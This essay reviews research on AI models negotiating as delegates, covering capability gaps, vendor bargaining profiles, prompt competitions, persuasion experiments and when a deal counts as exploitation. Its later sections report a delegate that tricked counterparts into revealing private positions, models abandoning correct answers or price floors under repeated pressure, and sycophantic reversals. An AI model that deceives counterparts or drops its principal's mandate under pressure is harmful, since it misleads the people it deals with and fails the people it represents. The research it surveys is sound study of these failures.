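The more capable model got a larger share as both buyer and seller. Upgrading from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 raised a buyer's share by 10.4 percentage points against a GPT-5-mini seller, but by only 2.7 points against a GPT-5.2 seller. The same upgrade raised a seller's share by 6.7 points against a GPT-5-mini buyer and 14.4 points against a GPT-5.2 buyer. As in the simulated market of Zhu and colleagues, the seller's model mattered more. Liang and Xu's figure of about 17 points for the effect of capability compares the two mixed pairings, in which both delegates change at once. A principal who upgrades only its own delegate gains between 3 and 14 points.

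GPT-5.2 seems to have done better as a seller partly by waiting. Its negotiations with a GPT-5-mini buyer lasted 0.43 rounds longer than those with the roles reversed, and it earned $931 on average, compared with $680 for a GPT-5-mini seller facing GPT-5.2. The mixed pairs created as much surplus as the matched ones, so the stronger model's gain came out of the weaker model's share. These results come from one pair of models, but they agree with the earlier results for the Qwen2.5 family and for Claude.

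### Bargaining profiles across vendors

When two copies of the same model negotiated, how they divided the surplus depended on which vendor made the model. Averaged over the three tiers, buyers got 40% of the surplus when both sides used an OpenAI model, 50% with Google's models and 70% with Qwen. The two copies have equal ability, so these differences reflect how each vendor's models behave as buyers and as sellers. Among the Qwen models, the buyer's share rose with capability, from 53% at the baseline tier to 91% for the flagship.

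Liang and Xu then had the three flagship models negotiate with one another. The table shows the buyer's share in both these and the earlier negotiations. The figure for Qwen3-Max buying from GPT-5.2 follows from the averages they report.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro sells | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
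| Qwen3-Max sells | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller. It kept an average of 27.3% of the surplus against the other two vendors' flagships, compared with 43.3% for GPT-5.2 and 47.9% for Gemini-3-Pro. Yet when each model negotiated with itself, Qwen3-Max created about as much value as the other two.

Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest of the three models in these mixed pairings, with an average share of 66.7% of the surplus as a buyer. That average includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, the weakest seller, while Qwen3-Max's own cross-vendor average does not, so comparing the two favors Gemini-3-Pro. When both bought from the same seller, Qwen3-Max got a larger share every time. Qwen3-Max would therefore have been the best choice for a firm that only buys and the worst for one that only sells. Gemini-3-Pro has the best claim to be the strongest all-round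 bargainer, since it averaged more than half of the surplus against each rival across both roles.

The models' written reasoning partly shows how the profiles work. Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus. GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering its costs. As a seller, Qwen3-Max tended to add a margin to its costs and wait for the other side. The profiles do not depend entirely on persuasive language, because the differences between vendors persisted when the models could exchange only numbers. Some individual models' results did change, such as those of GPT-5-mini's buyers, whose share of the surplus rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. Liang and Xu suggest that the vendors' training may explain the profiles, but their experiment cannot identify which part of it.

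The researchers conclude that a vendor's profile can override capability. Their data support a slightly weaker claim, that flagships of similar general ability can get very different shares. They never paired one vendor's flagship with another vendor's smaller model, so they did not test whether a favourable profile can outweigh a large capability gap. Lack of skill may also partly explain Qwen3-Max's problem as a seller. When it sold to GPT-5.2, the contracts created only 91.9% of the possible surplus, compared with more than 98% when it bought from GPT-5.2.

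*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Google DeepMind, 2026) also found that 216 people and several leading language models earned comparable surpluses within their own groups in multi-player bargaining games, but traded differently. Statistical agents built for the games earned the most, although other players often rejected their aggressive proposals.

A profile can also fit the situation poorly. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people with four language models in settings that included six with unequal bargaining power. People adapted to their circumstances, while the models tended to make offers near the extremes of the range in which a deal was possible, whatever their leverage. A delegate like this might do well when its principal has the stronger position but waste time or lose deals otherwise.

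Liang and Xu advise firms to simulate negotiations between the specific pair of models before delegating. That is practical for a company that controls both sides of a transaction. A principal that doesn't know which model it will face can only test its delegate against a range of likely ones, and the results may soon be out of date because vendors keep changing their models.

### How patience came to explain 90%

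In Liang and Xu's experiments, the discount factors in the prompt had the most consistent effect on how the delegates divided the surplus. The prompt gave both delegates these factors, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.9 and represented each side's patience. In the main experiment, buyers got 70.9% of the surplus when their factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 40.2% when the factors were reversed. Rubinstein's model predicts this direction, but the delegates divided the surplus much more evenly than rational players would. In the model, the buyer gets about 91% in the first case and 13% in the second.

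Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variance in the buyer's share. That is 90% of the variation that the four factors they used to predict the share jointly explain, not 90% of the outcome. They estimated each factor's contribution by averaging over the different orders in which the factors can enter the calculation.

| Factor | Share of all variation explained |
|---|---|
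| Patience | 13.8% |
| Model tier | 1.3% |
| High or low demand | 0.3% |
| Who proposes first | 0.0% |
| All four together | 15.4% |

The four factors together account for 15.4% of the variation. Patience contributes 13.8 of those percentage points, or about 90% of the total they account for. The remaining 84.6% of the variation comes from everything else, including chance and differences between vendors.

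The result depends heavily on the design. The calculation uses only negotiations between copies of the same model, so moving up a tier improved both sides at once. It therefore could not measure the benefit of having a better model than the counterpart. The four factors also left out the vendor, even though the buyer's average share differed by 30 points between Qwen and OpenAI, as much as it did between the two patience settings above. Finally, patience varied widely, and it would probably have explained far less if its settings had ranged only from 0.85 to 0.9.

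When Liang and Xu paired a stronger model with a weaker one, patience still had a larger effect than capability. In negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers' shares ranged from about 26% to 67% depending on the patience settings, a span of about 40 points. Switching which model was the buyer changed the buyer's share by 17 points.

A principal writes the prompt, so it could try to gain by misstating its patience. Liang and Xu tested this by varying the discount factor in the prompt while calculating results at the principal's true one. For sellers with a true factor of 0.7, telling the delegate to use 0.9 gave the best average result with seven of the nine models, which supports the idea that appearing patient helps. But when the true factor was 0.9, misstating it did not improve sellers' average results with any model, while buyers did better with five of the nine models when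 the prompt understated their patience. With GPT-5-mini, buyers gained 234 payoff units this way, in a game where the full surplus averages about 1,560. A less patient delegate may settle sooner and so lose less to delay.

These gains are probably somewhat too high, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results. They also presented each prompted factor to the counterpart as a fact, and did not test what happens when patience is private.

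### Knowing what the other side wants

A capable model might claim more because it understands its counterpart better. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the sale of a car. The delegates, both running Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms, including the price, delivery date, interior and warranty. Each delegate had its own randomly drawn priorities.

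In some trials, the researchers gave a delegate a ranked list of the other side's priorities. A seller who learns that the buyer badly wants a luxury interior should be able to offer it in return for a higher price. The table shows how well each side did, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is that side's ideal contract. Each row covers 100 trials.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
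|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss is less certain, at under twice its standard error, but there is no sign that the list helped the seller.

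The sellers had understood the list. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract each delegate's beliefs from its written reasoning, and found that informed delegates identified the counterpart's priorities much more accurately than uninformed ones did. But the sellers then moved their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted without getting much in return. When the two sides preferred different options for features such as the model or interior, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior received an average price within $1,000 of what other sellers received.

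The final price also depended more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. A delegate that makes a bold first offer might therefore do better than one that understands its counterpart perfectly.

The researchers tried to fix the problem by making each delegate write down, before every offer, what it would give and what it would ask for in return. This did not bring informed delegates' deals measurably closer to efficient ones, and the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%. The delegates could describe a sensible exchange but did not keep to a consistent plan over several rounds.

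Cosentino and colleagues show that understanding a counterpart and profiting from it are separate skills, at least in this model. Their main experiment had no capability gap, so a more capable model might still have used the list better. Part of the result may also be specific to Qwen. The sellers' readiness to accommodate the buyer resembles what Liang and Xu found with Qwen3-Max, although the researchers also ran their experiments on DeepSeek-R1.

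### Model size in five simple games

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) went beyond bargaining and tested ten openly available models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, against one another in five classic games from economics and game theory. The models chose moves without talking. Each pairing played a game 300 times.

Across all five games, the correlation between a model's size and its score was only 0.37. It was highest, at 0.66, in a game where two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as their total output rises. In the stag hunt, where players gain most if both cooperate, the correlation was 0.12.

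The smallest Granite model, with 3 billion parameters, had the highest average score in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. It consistently used the best strategy, which is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. This strategy is so simple that a bigger model has little advantage. The small model's lead over Llama3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, was within the margin of error, but it clearly beat the Granite model ten times its size.

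In the game of chicken, each player can dare or give way, and the worst result comes when both dare. The 8-billion-parameter Granite model dared in 96% of rounds and scored 70 out of 100, while the smaller and larger Granite models never dared and both scored about 87. All three come from the same vendor, so a firm can't assume that a vendor's models will all behave alike in strategic situations.

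These results are weaker evidence about general ability than they seem, because model size is a rough measure of it. In the simulated market of Zhu and colleagues, bargaining strength followed benchmark scores much more closely than it followed size. Mammadli and colleagues might have found a closer link if they had used benchmark scores. They also acknowledge that their games leave out persuasion, so the results are better evidence about strategic choice than about haggling.

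### The dispute over instructions

In Anthropic's two markets, a delegate's model seemed to matter more than its instructions, but other researchers have found that instructions matter a great deal. In the largest study, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition to find out which prompts make good negotiators. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, puts the final total at more than 180,000 negotiations, with participants from over 40 countries.

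Each participant wrote a prompt for a negotiating delegate, tested it in practice negotiations and revised it. The delegates then competed in a tournament with three tasks: selling a chair, agreeing a rental contract and settling the terms of a job. Every delegate ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in results came from the prompts and from chance.

The prompts varied widely. An MIT Sloan School of Management announcement carried by GlobeNewswire (2026) describes one called "The Art of the Deal", which told its delegate to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other delegates often walked away, so it claimed little value overall. "Therapist 2.0" told its delegate to build rapport and then use everything it learned to get the most out of the deal. This approach worked well.

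Vaccaro and colleagues had a language model score each delegate's prompt for warmth and dominance. Warm delegates reached deals more often and, in the rental and job negotiations, earned more overall, but they got less from the deals they reached than colder delegates did. Dominant delegates got more from the deals they made but created less value with the other side. A trait that helps a delegate reach deals can therefore reduce its share of them, even when the underlying model is the same.

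The overall winner was a prompt that made the delegate set its limits, rank its goals, consider what the other side might want and compare strategies before it bargained. This delegate reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and, in the 2025 version of the results, ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it. The delegate that claimed the most value exploited others by tricking them into revealing their private positions.

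Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) also found that negotiated results depend on who writes the prompt. According to Liang and Xu's summary, the researchers kept the model fixed and had different people write the instructions, and the differences between those people carried over into the results and even grew.

These findings don't directly contradict Anthropic's. Both studies held the model constant, so they show that prompts can change the results but not whether prompts matter more than models. Anthropic varied both, and its conclusion about which matters more depends on how much it varied each.

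The prompts differed much more in the competition than in Project Deal, where the aggressive and friendly instructions differed mostly in manner. The competition's entrants had time to practise, prizes to win and the freedom to tell the delegate how to prepare, what to ask and when to stop. The best prompts changed the delegate's procedure as well as its tone. Liang and Xu's results point the same way, since changing a discount factor moved the division by tens of percentage points, though the counterpart in their experiment also learned the discount factor.

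Differences between the tasks probably contributed as well. A delegate in the competition had one counterpart at a time and got nothing if the talks broke down. A seller in Project Deal who put off one buyer could try another, so being warm or rude mattered less. The rental and job negotiations also had several terms to trade, so careful preparation could help more than it could when haggling over the price of a used book.

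The choice of model may have exaggerated the effect of prompts. Vaccaro and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini partly because it followed instructions more faithfully than the other OpenAI models and settings they tried. In Liang and Xu's study, it agreed to loss-making contracts more often than any other model. It also had no reasoning mode, so telling it to think through its limits before bargaining may have made it do something that newer models already do. Liang and Xu found that making GPT-5.2 reason for longer sped up its negotiations but did not significantly change how it divided the surplus, which suggests that the winning prompt might help a current model less.

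The range of prompts seems to be the most important difference, because it is the largest and because it also explains why Project Swap, with its more controlled reruns, found a small benefit from ruthless instructions while Project Deal found none. But no study has yet varied both prompts and models widely in the same negotiations. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that researchers could reuse the competition's prompts with other models. Testing them on models of several sizes and from several vendors would show how much of a good prompt's advantage remains when the model changes.

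## When a weaker delegate is exploited or persuaded

In the prompt-writing competition, the delegate that claimed the most value tricked its counterparts into revealing their private positions. The other participants got worse terms as a result, though these terms didn't necessarily violate their instructions. A more capable counterpart might do more damage by getting a delegate to accept a deal worse than no deal, or to abandon a limit its principal set.

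### Which bad deals count as exploitation

The bicycle again costs the seller $60 and is worth $100 to the buyer. The table shows three disappointing sales that the seller's delegate could make.

| Seller's mandate | Price | Owner's gain | What went wrong | Exploitation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell for at least $60 | $65 | $5 | Poor price within the mandate | No |
| Get the best price you can | $55 | −$5 | Deal at a loss | Yes |
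| Sell for at least $90 | $80 | $20 | Breach of a stated floor | Yes |

The delegate that sold the bicycle for $55 had no stated limit to break, but selling was still a mistake because the owner would have been better off keeping it.

The $80 sale counts as exploitation and the $65 sale does not, even though the owner earns four times as much from the $80 sale. The owner set the $90 floor to earn the $30 that a committed seller can get, and the buyer saved $10 because the delegate gave up the floor. The definition therefore covers deals in which the delegate failed at its task and the counterpart benefited, regardless of how much the owner earned.

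A delegate's beliefs can also change, which can lead to any of the three results. Suppose the buyer's delegate convinces the seller's delegate that similar bicycles now sell for $50. The seller's delegate might then accept $65, $55 or $80, depending on its mandate. It might also believe the claim and still refuse anything below $90. Whether a change of belief amounts to exploitation therefore depends on the deal that follows.

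A sale at $65 is still within the mandate even if the buyer's claim about other bicycles is a lie, though the buyer may be acting dishonestly or illegally. It is useful to distinguish lying from exploitation because they call for different remedies. A delegate that never goes below its $60 floor can still be misled by a false claim into accepting $65, so to prevent that the owner needs a delegate that can check the claim.

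Breaches are also easier to discover than poor prices, because an owner can compare the sale price with the floor. In Project Deal, most people with weaker delegates gave little sign of noticing that they had got worse terms.

### Unprompted errors and true arguments

Suppose the seller's delegate adds up its costs wrongly and offers the bicycle for $55 in its first message, and the buyer's delegate accepts. The buyer's delegate did nothing to cause the mistake and may not know about it. The buyer still gains from it, so this is exploitation by the definition used here.

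The definition includes mistakes that the counterpart neither caused nor noticed, because the owner still loses $5. Excluding them would be closer to everyday usage, in which exploiting someone implies some intent, but an observer would then have to establish what a language model noticed or intended.

The broader definition has a drawback too, because it includes losses unrelated to a capability gap. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, for example, the loss-making contracts arose between copies of the same model. To find out whether a stronger counterpart makes such losses more common, researchers have to compare error rates across counterparts. Suppose a delegate sells at a loss in 8% of its deals with a copy of itself and in 20% of its deals with a stronger model. Only the additional 12 percentage points would be evidence that the stronger model causes mistakes. If the rate were 8% against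 every counterpart, the main remedy would be to improve the delegate's arithmetic.

Exploitation is harder to identify when the argument that persuades the weaker delegate is true. Suppose the owner has set a floor of $90, and the buyer's delegate correctly points out a crack in the frame that the owner had missed, visible in a photograph. The owner's delegate agrees to $80, and the owner later says she would have done the same. The delegate went below its floor and the buyer gained, but it seems wrong to call this exploitation when the owner approves.

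The simplest repair, excusing every breach that the principal would have approved at the time, excuses too much. Suppose the buyer's delegate argues instead that a sale at $80 earns the owner $20, while no sale earns her nothing. That is also true, and an owner facing a buyer who refuses to pay more would probably accept the argument. But she set the $90 floor to stop this argument from working. If her approval excused the breach, it would excuse any price above $60, and the floor would have no effect.

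Only the argument about the crack gives the owner new information. She would have set a lower floor if she had known about the crack, but she already knew that $80 was better than nothing and chose $90 anyway. A breach should therefore count as exploitation unless it rests on a true fact that would have led the principal to write a different mandate. By this test, a buyer who points out the crack does not exploit the seller's delegate, but one who argues that a sale below her floor is better than nothing does.

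The test is easier to apply afterwards than during a negotiation. The delegate may be unable to tell whether the crack is real or what the owner would have written had she known about it. If it lowers its price for cracks, buyers have a reason to invent them. Some principals may prefer a delegate that ignores all such arguments, even if it occasionally loses a sale they would have wanted.

### The target matters more than the persuader

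A more capable model could be better at changing a delegate's beliefs, and so could cause more losses and breaches. Several research groups have had models try to persuade one another, but mostly about exam questions and matters of opinion.

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and several smaller open models. Three could answer with or without reasoning first, making ten set-ups in all. In one part of the experiment, the persuader argued for a particular wrong answer to multiple-choice exam questions that the target had answered correctly. In the other, the target had supported, opposed or taken no side on each of 1,000 debatable claims, and the persuader argued for a different position.

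The researchers ranked the models by mathematical ability. Nearly every persuader did better against weaker targets. With the same target, the success rate differed much less between stronger and weaker persuaders. The researchers concluded that using a stronger persuader does little to improve the chance of success on simple questions.

Zhao and colleagues also report that reasoning raised persuasion rates by 21 percentage points on average when the target saw the persuader's private reasoning as well as its message. When the target saw only the message, reasoning made Gemini-2.5-flash 8.7 points less persuasive and Qwen3-32B 2.4 points less, while Tencent's Hunyuan-7B gained 1.7 points. The researchers suggest that a persuader that reasons first may produce a message with conflicting content.

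They then replaced the private reasoning with other text to find out why it had helped.

| What the target saw in addition to the message | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random text of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the same question | 32.4% |

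Meaningless padding raised the persuasion rate about four fifths as much as real reasoning did, and repeating the conclusion raised it more than either. This may help explain why the persuader's ability mattered so little, since a weak model can write a long message or repeat itself as easily as a strong one. Content still mattered, though, because the persuasion rate fell below its starting point when the added reasoning came from a different model and did not match the message.

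Reasoning helped the targets more reliably. On the exam questions, targets that reasoned before answering were 3.4 points less likely to adopt the wrong answer when they saw only the message, and 10.4 points less likely when they also saw the persuader's reasoning. The models were generally easier to persuade on matters of opinion than on questions with a correct answer, although the researchers left o4-mini out of the opinion tests because it refused to answer many of them. The fair price of a used bicycle is closer to a matter of opinion, so the exam results may understate how easily a delegate would change its mind about the price.

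Roy (2025) seems to reach a different conclusion in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, a master's thesis at Eindhoven University of Technology. Roy compared nine small open models, each of which played both persuader and target. The models took on personas, such as a Ghanaian fisherman or a German metalworker, and argued about propaganda claims. Roy measured the target's beliefs with five differently worded questions before and after it read the argument. The score is 0 if the beliefs stay the same and rises as they change.

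Mistral-Nemo was the most persuasive model, with an average score of about 0.15, and Phi-3-mini came third. These two were also the easiest to persuade. Roy suggests that the flexibility that lets a model argue well may also make it receptive to other models' arguments. If this were generally true, a principal could not choose a delegate that is both persuasive and hard to persuade.

Roy's own rankings give this idea only weak support. Llama-3.1-8B was the second most persuasive model and the third most resistant. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between persuasiveness and resistance is about −0.22, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

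Roy, like Zhao and colleagues, found that the choice of target mattered more than the choice of persuader. The average score varied by about 0.03 between the best and worst persuaders, but by about 0.21 between the most and least resistant targets. Roy also compared four sizes of Qwen model. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, hardly changed its beliefs, while the 7-billion model changed the most. Making the persuader larger had little effect.

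The score measures how much the target's beliefs changed but not in which direction, so an argument that backfired would also count as persuasive. This limitation matters for bargaining because a seller could score as persuasive even if its argument led the buyer to offer less.

### When the better advocate wins

The persuader's ability mattered more in an experiment with newer models and legal disputes. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeal cases that had divided the judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models, acting as advocates, wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty model set-ups, acting as judges, then received the facts and two opposing arguments, each by a different advocate.

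Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each would win half the time if the judge ignored the arguments. In the most unequal pairings, usually GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o, the better advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. It won about 70% of the time when GPT-5.1 was the judge and about 90% when DeepSeek's non-reasoning chat model was.

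Two differences in design probably explain why the persuader mattered so much more here. In the exam questions, the persuader had to argue for a wrong answer, which limits how good even a capable model's argument can be. The appeal cases had divided professional judges, so both sides had a reasonable argument. The judge also saw the two arguments side by side, so a small difference in quality could decide the case.

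A price negotiation has something in common with each experiment. Like the appeal cases, it often has no correct answer, which gives a skilled advocate more to work with. But the seller's delegate hears arguments only from the buyer's side and compares them with its own instructions, not with a rival advocate's arguments.

Some weak judges seemed surprisingly hard to persuade. The advocate's identity had the least effect on the decisions of GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, when it used minimal reasoning. To find out why, Suttle and Lillis repeated some trials with the order of the parties and arguments reversed, which should not affect a legal decision. The model changed its decision in 58% of these trials. It seems to have been unable to tell the better argument from the worse one, rather than being firm in its own view. In a negotiation, a delegate like this might ignore a clever argument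 and then concede for no good reason.

### Holding an answer under pressure

A negotiating counterpart can also repeat a demand many times. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) tested how nine models respond to sustained pressure, using 650 difficult exam questions and 472 questions about safety, such as how to respond to a harmful request. Whenever a model answered correctly, the researchers sent it three messages in a row insisting on a wrong answer. Some messages cited evidence or experts, others appealed to emotion, and the simplest only repeated the wrong answer.

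The table shows the results for six of the models, averaged over the different kinds of message.

| Model | Exam questions correct at first | Correct exam answers abandoned | Correct safety answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 51.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.1% | 71.3% | 24.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.5% | 85.8% | 26.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 40.0% | 67.8% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.7% | 89.7% | 75.1% |
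| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.4% | 96.7% | 94.2% |

GPT-4o was the most resistant model, but after receiving misleading messages it kept only about 49% of the exam answers it had originally got right. Tan and colleagues highlight a lower figure, 27.32%, and describe it in one passage as the share of cases in which the model kept its correct answer. By their own definition, however, it is the model's accuracy on all the questions after the misleading messages, including those it got wrong at the start.

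More capable models tended to resist persuasion better, but not always. Qwen2-7B abandoned fewer exam answers than GPT-4o-mini did, and far fewer than its successor, Qwen2.5-7B. On the safety questions, the newer version was also easier to mislead in all three open-model families the researchers compared. They suspect that training on human preferences has made newer models more agreeable.

Better arguments helped only against the stronger targets. Averaged over both kinds of question, simple repetition led the two OpenAI models to abandon 32% of their correct answers, and messages citing evidence raised this to 41%. The open models abandoned 76% after simple repetition and slightly fewer after messages citing evidence. If this carries over to bargaining, a better argument would help a buyer's delegate more when the seller's delegate is strong. When the seller's delegate is weak, the buyer's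 would not need to be particularly capable, because insisting on $70 three times might be enough.

Tan and colleagues wrote the misleading messages in advance, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, so every target faced the same persuader. Their results show that some models are much easier to persuade than others, but not whether a more capable persuader would have swayed them more.

Suttle and Lillis ran a similar one-sided test with more recent models. Each judge first decided a case from the facts alone, then read an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result and decided again. In one version, the judge saw the facts and the argument but not its earlier decision. In the other, its earlier decision was still in the conversation, and the argument came as the user's reply. The table shows how often seven of the judges, all set to reason before answering, changed their decision.

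| Judge | Earlier decision hidden | Earlier decision visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 75% |
| GPT-5-nano | 70% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72% | 78% |
| Qwen3-32B | 93% | 69% |

The largest commercial models were much harder to persuade than the smaller ones when they could not see their earlier decision. When they could see it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed its decision five times as often as GPT-5.1. Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude models' behaviour to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which can result from training a model to be helpful.

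The version with the visible decision is more like a negotiation, because a delegate's earlier offers and refusals usually stay in the conversation. So two delegates of similar ability could differ greatly in how well they hold a position once the other side objects. A principal would have to test for this directly, since neither general benchmarks nor the version with the hidden decision would show it.

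Developers can also train a model to resist persuasion. Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of rejecting misleading messages, which cut the share of correct safety answers it abandoned from 94.2% to 0.7%. But when its first answer was wrong and the researchers argued for the right one, it accepted the correction only 1.2% of the time, down from 71.7% before the training. A delegate trained this way might hold the $90 floor against every trick but also ignore valid evidence that the frame is cracked.

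A second version, trained both to reject misleading messages and to accept valid corrections, did better on the safety questions, abandoning 14.0% of its correct answers and accepting 70.3% of corrections. The method worked less well on the exam questions, where the model still abandoned 73.5% of its correct answers. Even so, the safety results show that a small model does not have to be easy to persuade, and that its training can matter as much as its general ability.

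### A market where speed beats quality

A counterpart can also exploit a delegate's habits without persuading it of anything. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly by Microsoft researchers, in which AI agents act for customers and businesses. In one scenario, a customer's agent looks for a Mexican restaurant that serves particular dishes and has free parking. It searches for businesses, questions their agents, receives proposals and pays for an order. It does not know in advance which businesses can meet the request or what they charge, and the businesses' agents do not know the customer's budget.

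The researchers also tested whether the agents could be manipulated, and found that some models resisted better than others. But with every model they tested, the customers' agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so responding quickly gave an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as making a better offer.

Accepting the first proposal usually leads to a poor deal within the mandate, so it is not exploitation in the sense used here, but it could cost a customer money on every purchase. It could also reverse the usual advantage of a capable model, because a business whose delegate thinks for a minute and then makes an excellent offer might lose the sale to one whose cheaper delegate immediately makes a mediocre offer. The buyer's principal could reduce this problem without a better model by making the delegate wait for several proposals before choosing.

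### From changed answers to broken mandates

Most of these experiments measured whether a model changed its answer to a question, which is weaker evidence about negotiation than it may seem. A model should revise a belief when it hears a good argument, but a delegate should usually keep to the floor in its mandate even if it can't refute the argument against it. The seller's delegate could be persuaded that the bicycle is worth only $70 and still refuse to sell for less than $90. It could also sell below $90 without changing any belief, because its training left it inclined to reach agreements.

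The persuasion studies also differ from negotiation in that a model that changes its answer to an exam question usually violates no instruction, while a delegate that sells below its price floor violates an explicit one. If models follow explicit instructions more reliably than they defend their own answers, the danger to delegates is smaller than those studies suggest.

Two of the studies tested whether instructions help models resist persuasion. Tan and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to be cautious, accept correct information and resist anything that might be incorrect. The share of correct safety answers it abandoned fell from 94.2% to 81.1%, but the share for exam questions fell by less than two points. Zhao and colleagues had more success with a prompt that told targets to examine a message's logic and evidence and look for unsupported claims. This made several models harder to persuade,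 but they warn that it can also block useful corrections and that a persuader might learn to get around it.

Both prompts still asked the model to judge the argument. An order never to sell for less than $90 requires no such judgement, so it might hold better. A counterpart would have to challenge the order itself, for instance by arguing that it does not apply to a cracked bicycle. None of the persuasion studies tested that kind of argument against a stated limit.

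The other side's role may matter too. In the legal test where the judge could see its earlier decision, the objection came from the user, whom a helpful model tries to satisfy. A negotiating delegate's prompt can specify that the messages come from an opponent. That might make a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5 much firmer than the 55% figure implies, but only a negotiation experiment could confirm it.

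The budget breaches in Zhu and colleagues' simulated market are more direct evidence, although the breach rates are averages over all counterparts. To separate the effect of a stronger counterpart from the delegate's ordinary unreliability, researchers would have to give a delegate the same price floor in every negotiation, pair it with counterparts of different ability and count the breaches against each. They would also need to record the counterpart's arguments, because breaching the floor after the counterpart truthfully reports a cracked frame is different from breaching it after the counterpart demands a discount for the third time.

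The results also come from older models. GPT-4o, the strongest model that Tan and colleagues tested, dates from 2024, and newer versions have since replaced even GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. More recent delegates may be much harder to sway, as the large models in the legal test were when they could not see their earlier decisions. But upgrades don't always make a delegate firmer. Under pressure, Llama-3-8B abandoned 81% of its correct safety answers, while Meta's replacement for it, Llama-3.1-8B, abandoned 94%.

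## Whether commitment depends on the gap between delegates

An owner who tells her delegate to refuse anything below $90 rarely knows which model the buyer will use. The buyer's model does not affect the value of this price floor if the floor holds equally well against every model, but if it holds only against weaker ones, it loses value whenever buyers' delegates improve.

Let *H*(*d*, *a*) be the probability that a delegate with capability *d* keeps to its mandate against a counterpart with capability *a*. The delegate has absolute robustness if *H* is the same for every value of *a*. It has relative robustness if *H* falls as *a* rises above *d*.

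An absolutely robust delegate may not be firm. A delegate that breaks its floor in 10% of negotiations with every kind of buyer is absolutely robust. A delegate that breaks it in 1% of negotiations with weak buyers and 5% with strong ones is a better choice, even though it is not absolutely robust. Both terms describe only whether a delegate keeps to its limit, so one that never sells below $90 is absolutely robust even if it gets $98 from weak buyers and $90 from strong ones.

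The argument that commitment is relative has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A mandate has commitment value only if the counterpart expects the delegate to hold to it.
2. Whether the delegate holds depends on how well the counterpart argues.
3. Skill at arguing rises with capability.
4. So the commitment value of a mandate depends on the capability gap between the delegates.

The premises imply that a mandate is worth less against a more capable counterpart, but they do not fully support the conclusion that a more capable delegate would restore its value. That conclusion also requires that a delegate's own capability help it resist the counterpart. The persuasion studies mostly found that it does, with exceptions such as the Llama model that became easier to mislead after an upgrade.

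### What the buyer has to believe

Schelling held that a commitment works only if the other side can see it, and recent theory suggests that hiding one can badly hurt the party that holds it. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) analyses a borrower who may refuse to repay a loan. If the borrower refuses, a court gives its assets to the lender. A borrower with valuable assets has more to lose by defaulting, so lenders can trust its promises more.

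In Li's example, a borrower with assets worth 0.75 can credibly promise 50% interest, which attracts a large loan and earns the borrower 0.25. A borrower with assets worth 0.39 can credibly promise only 30% and earns 0.21. But if lenders cannot observe the assets, both borrowers earn 0.21. The richer borrower cannot prove that it has more assets by offering 50%, because the poorer one could make the same offer and then default. The result also relies on a standard assumption about how lenders interpret unexpected offers.

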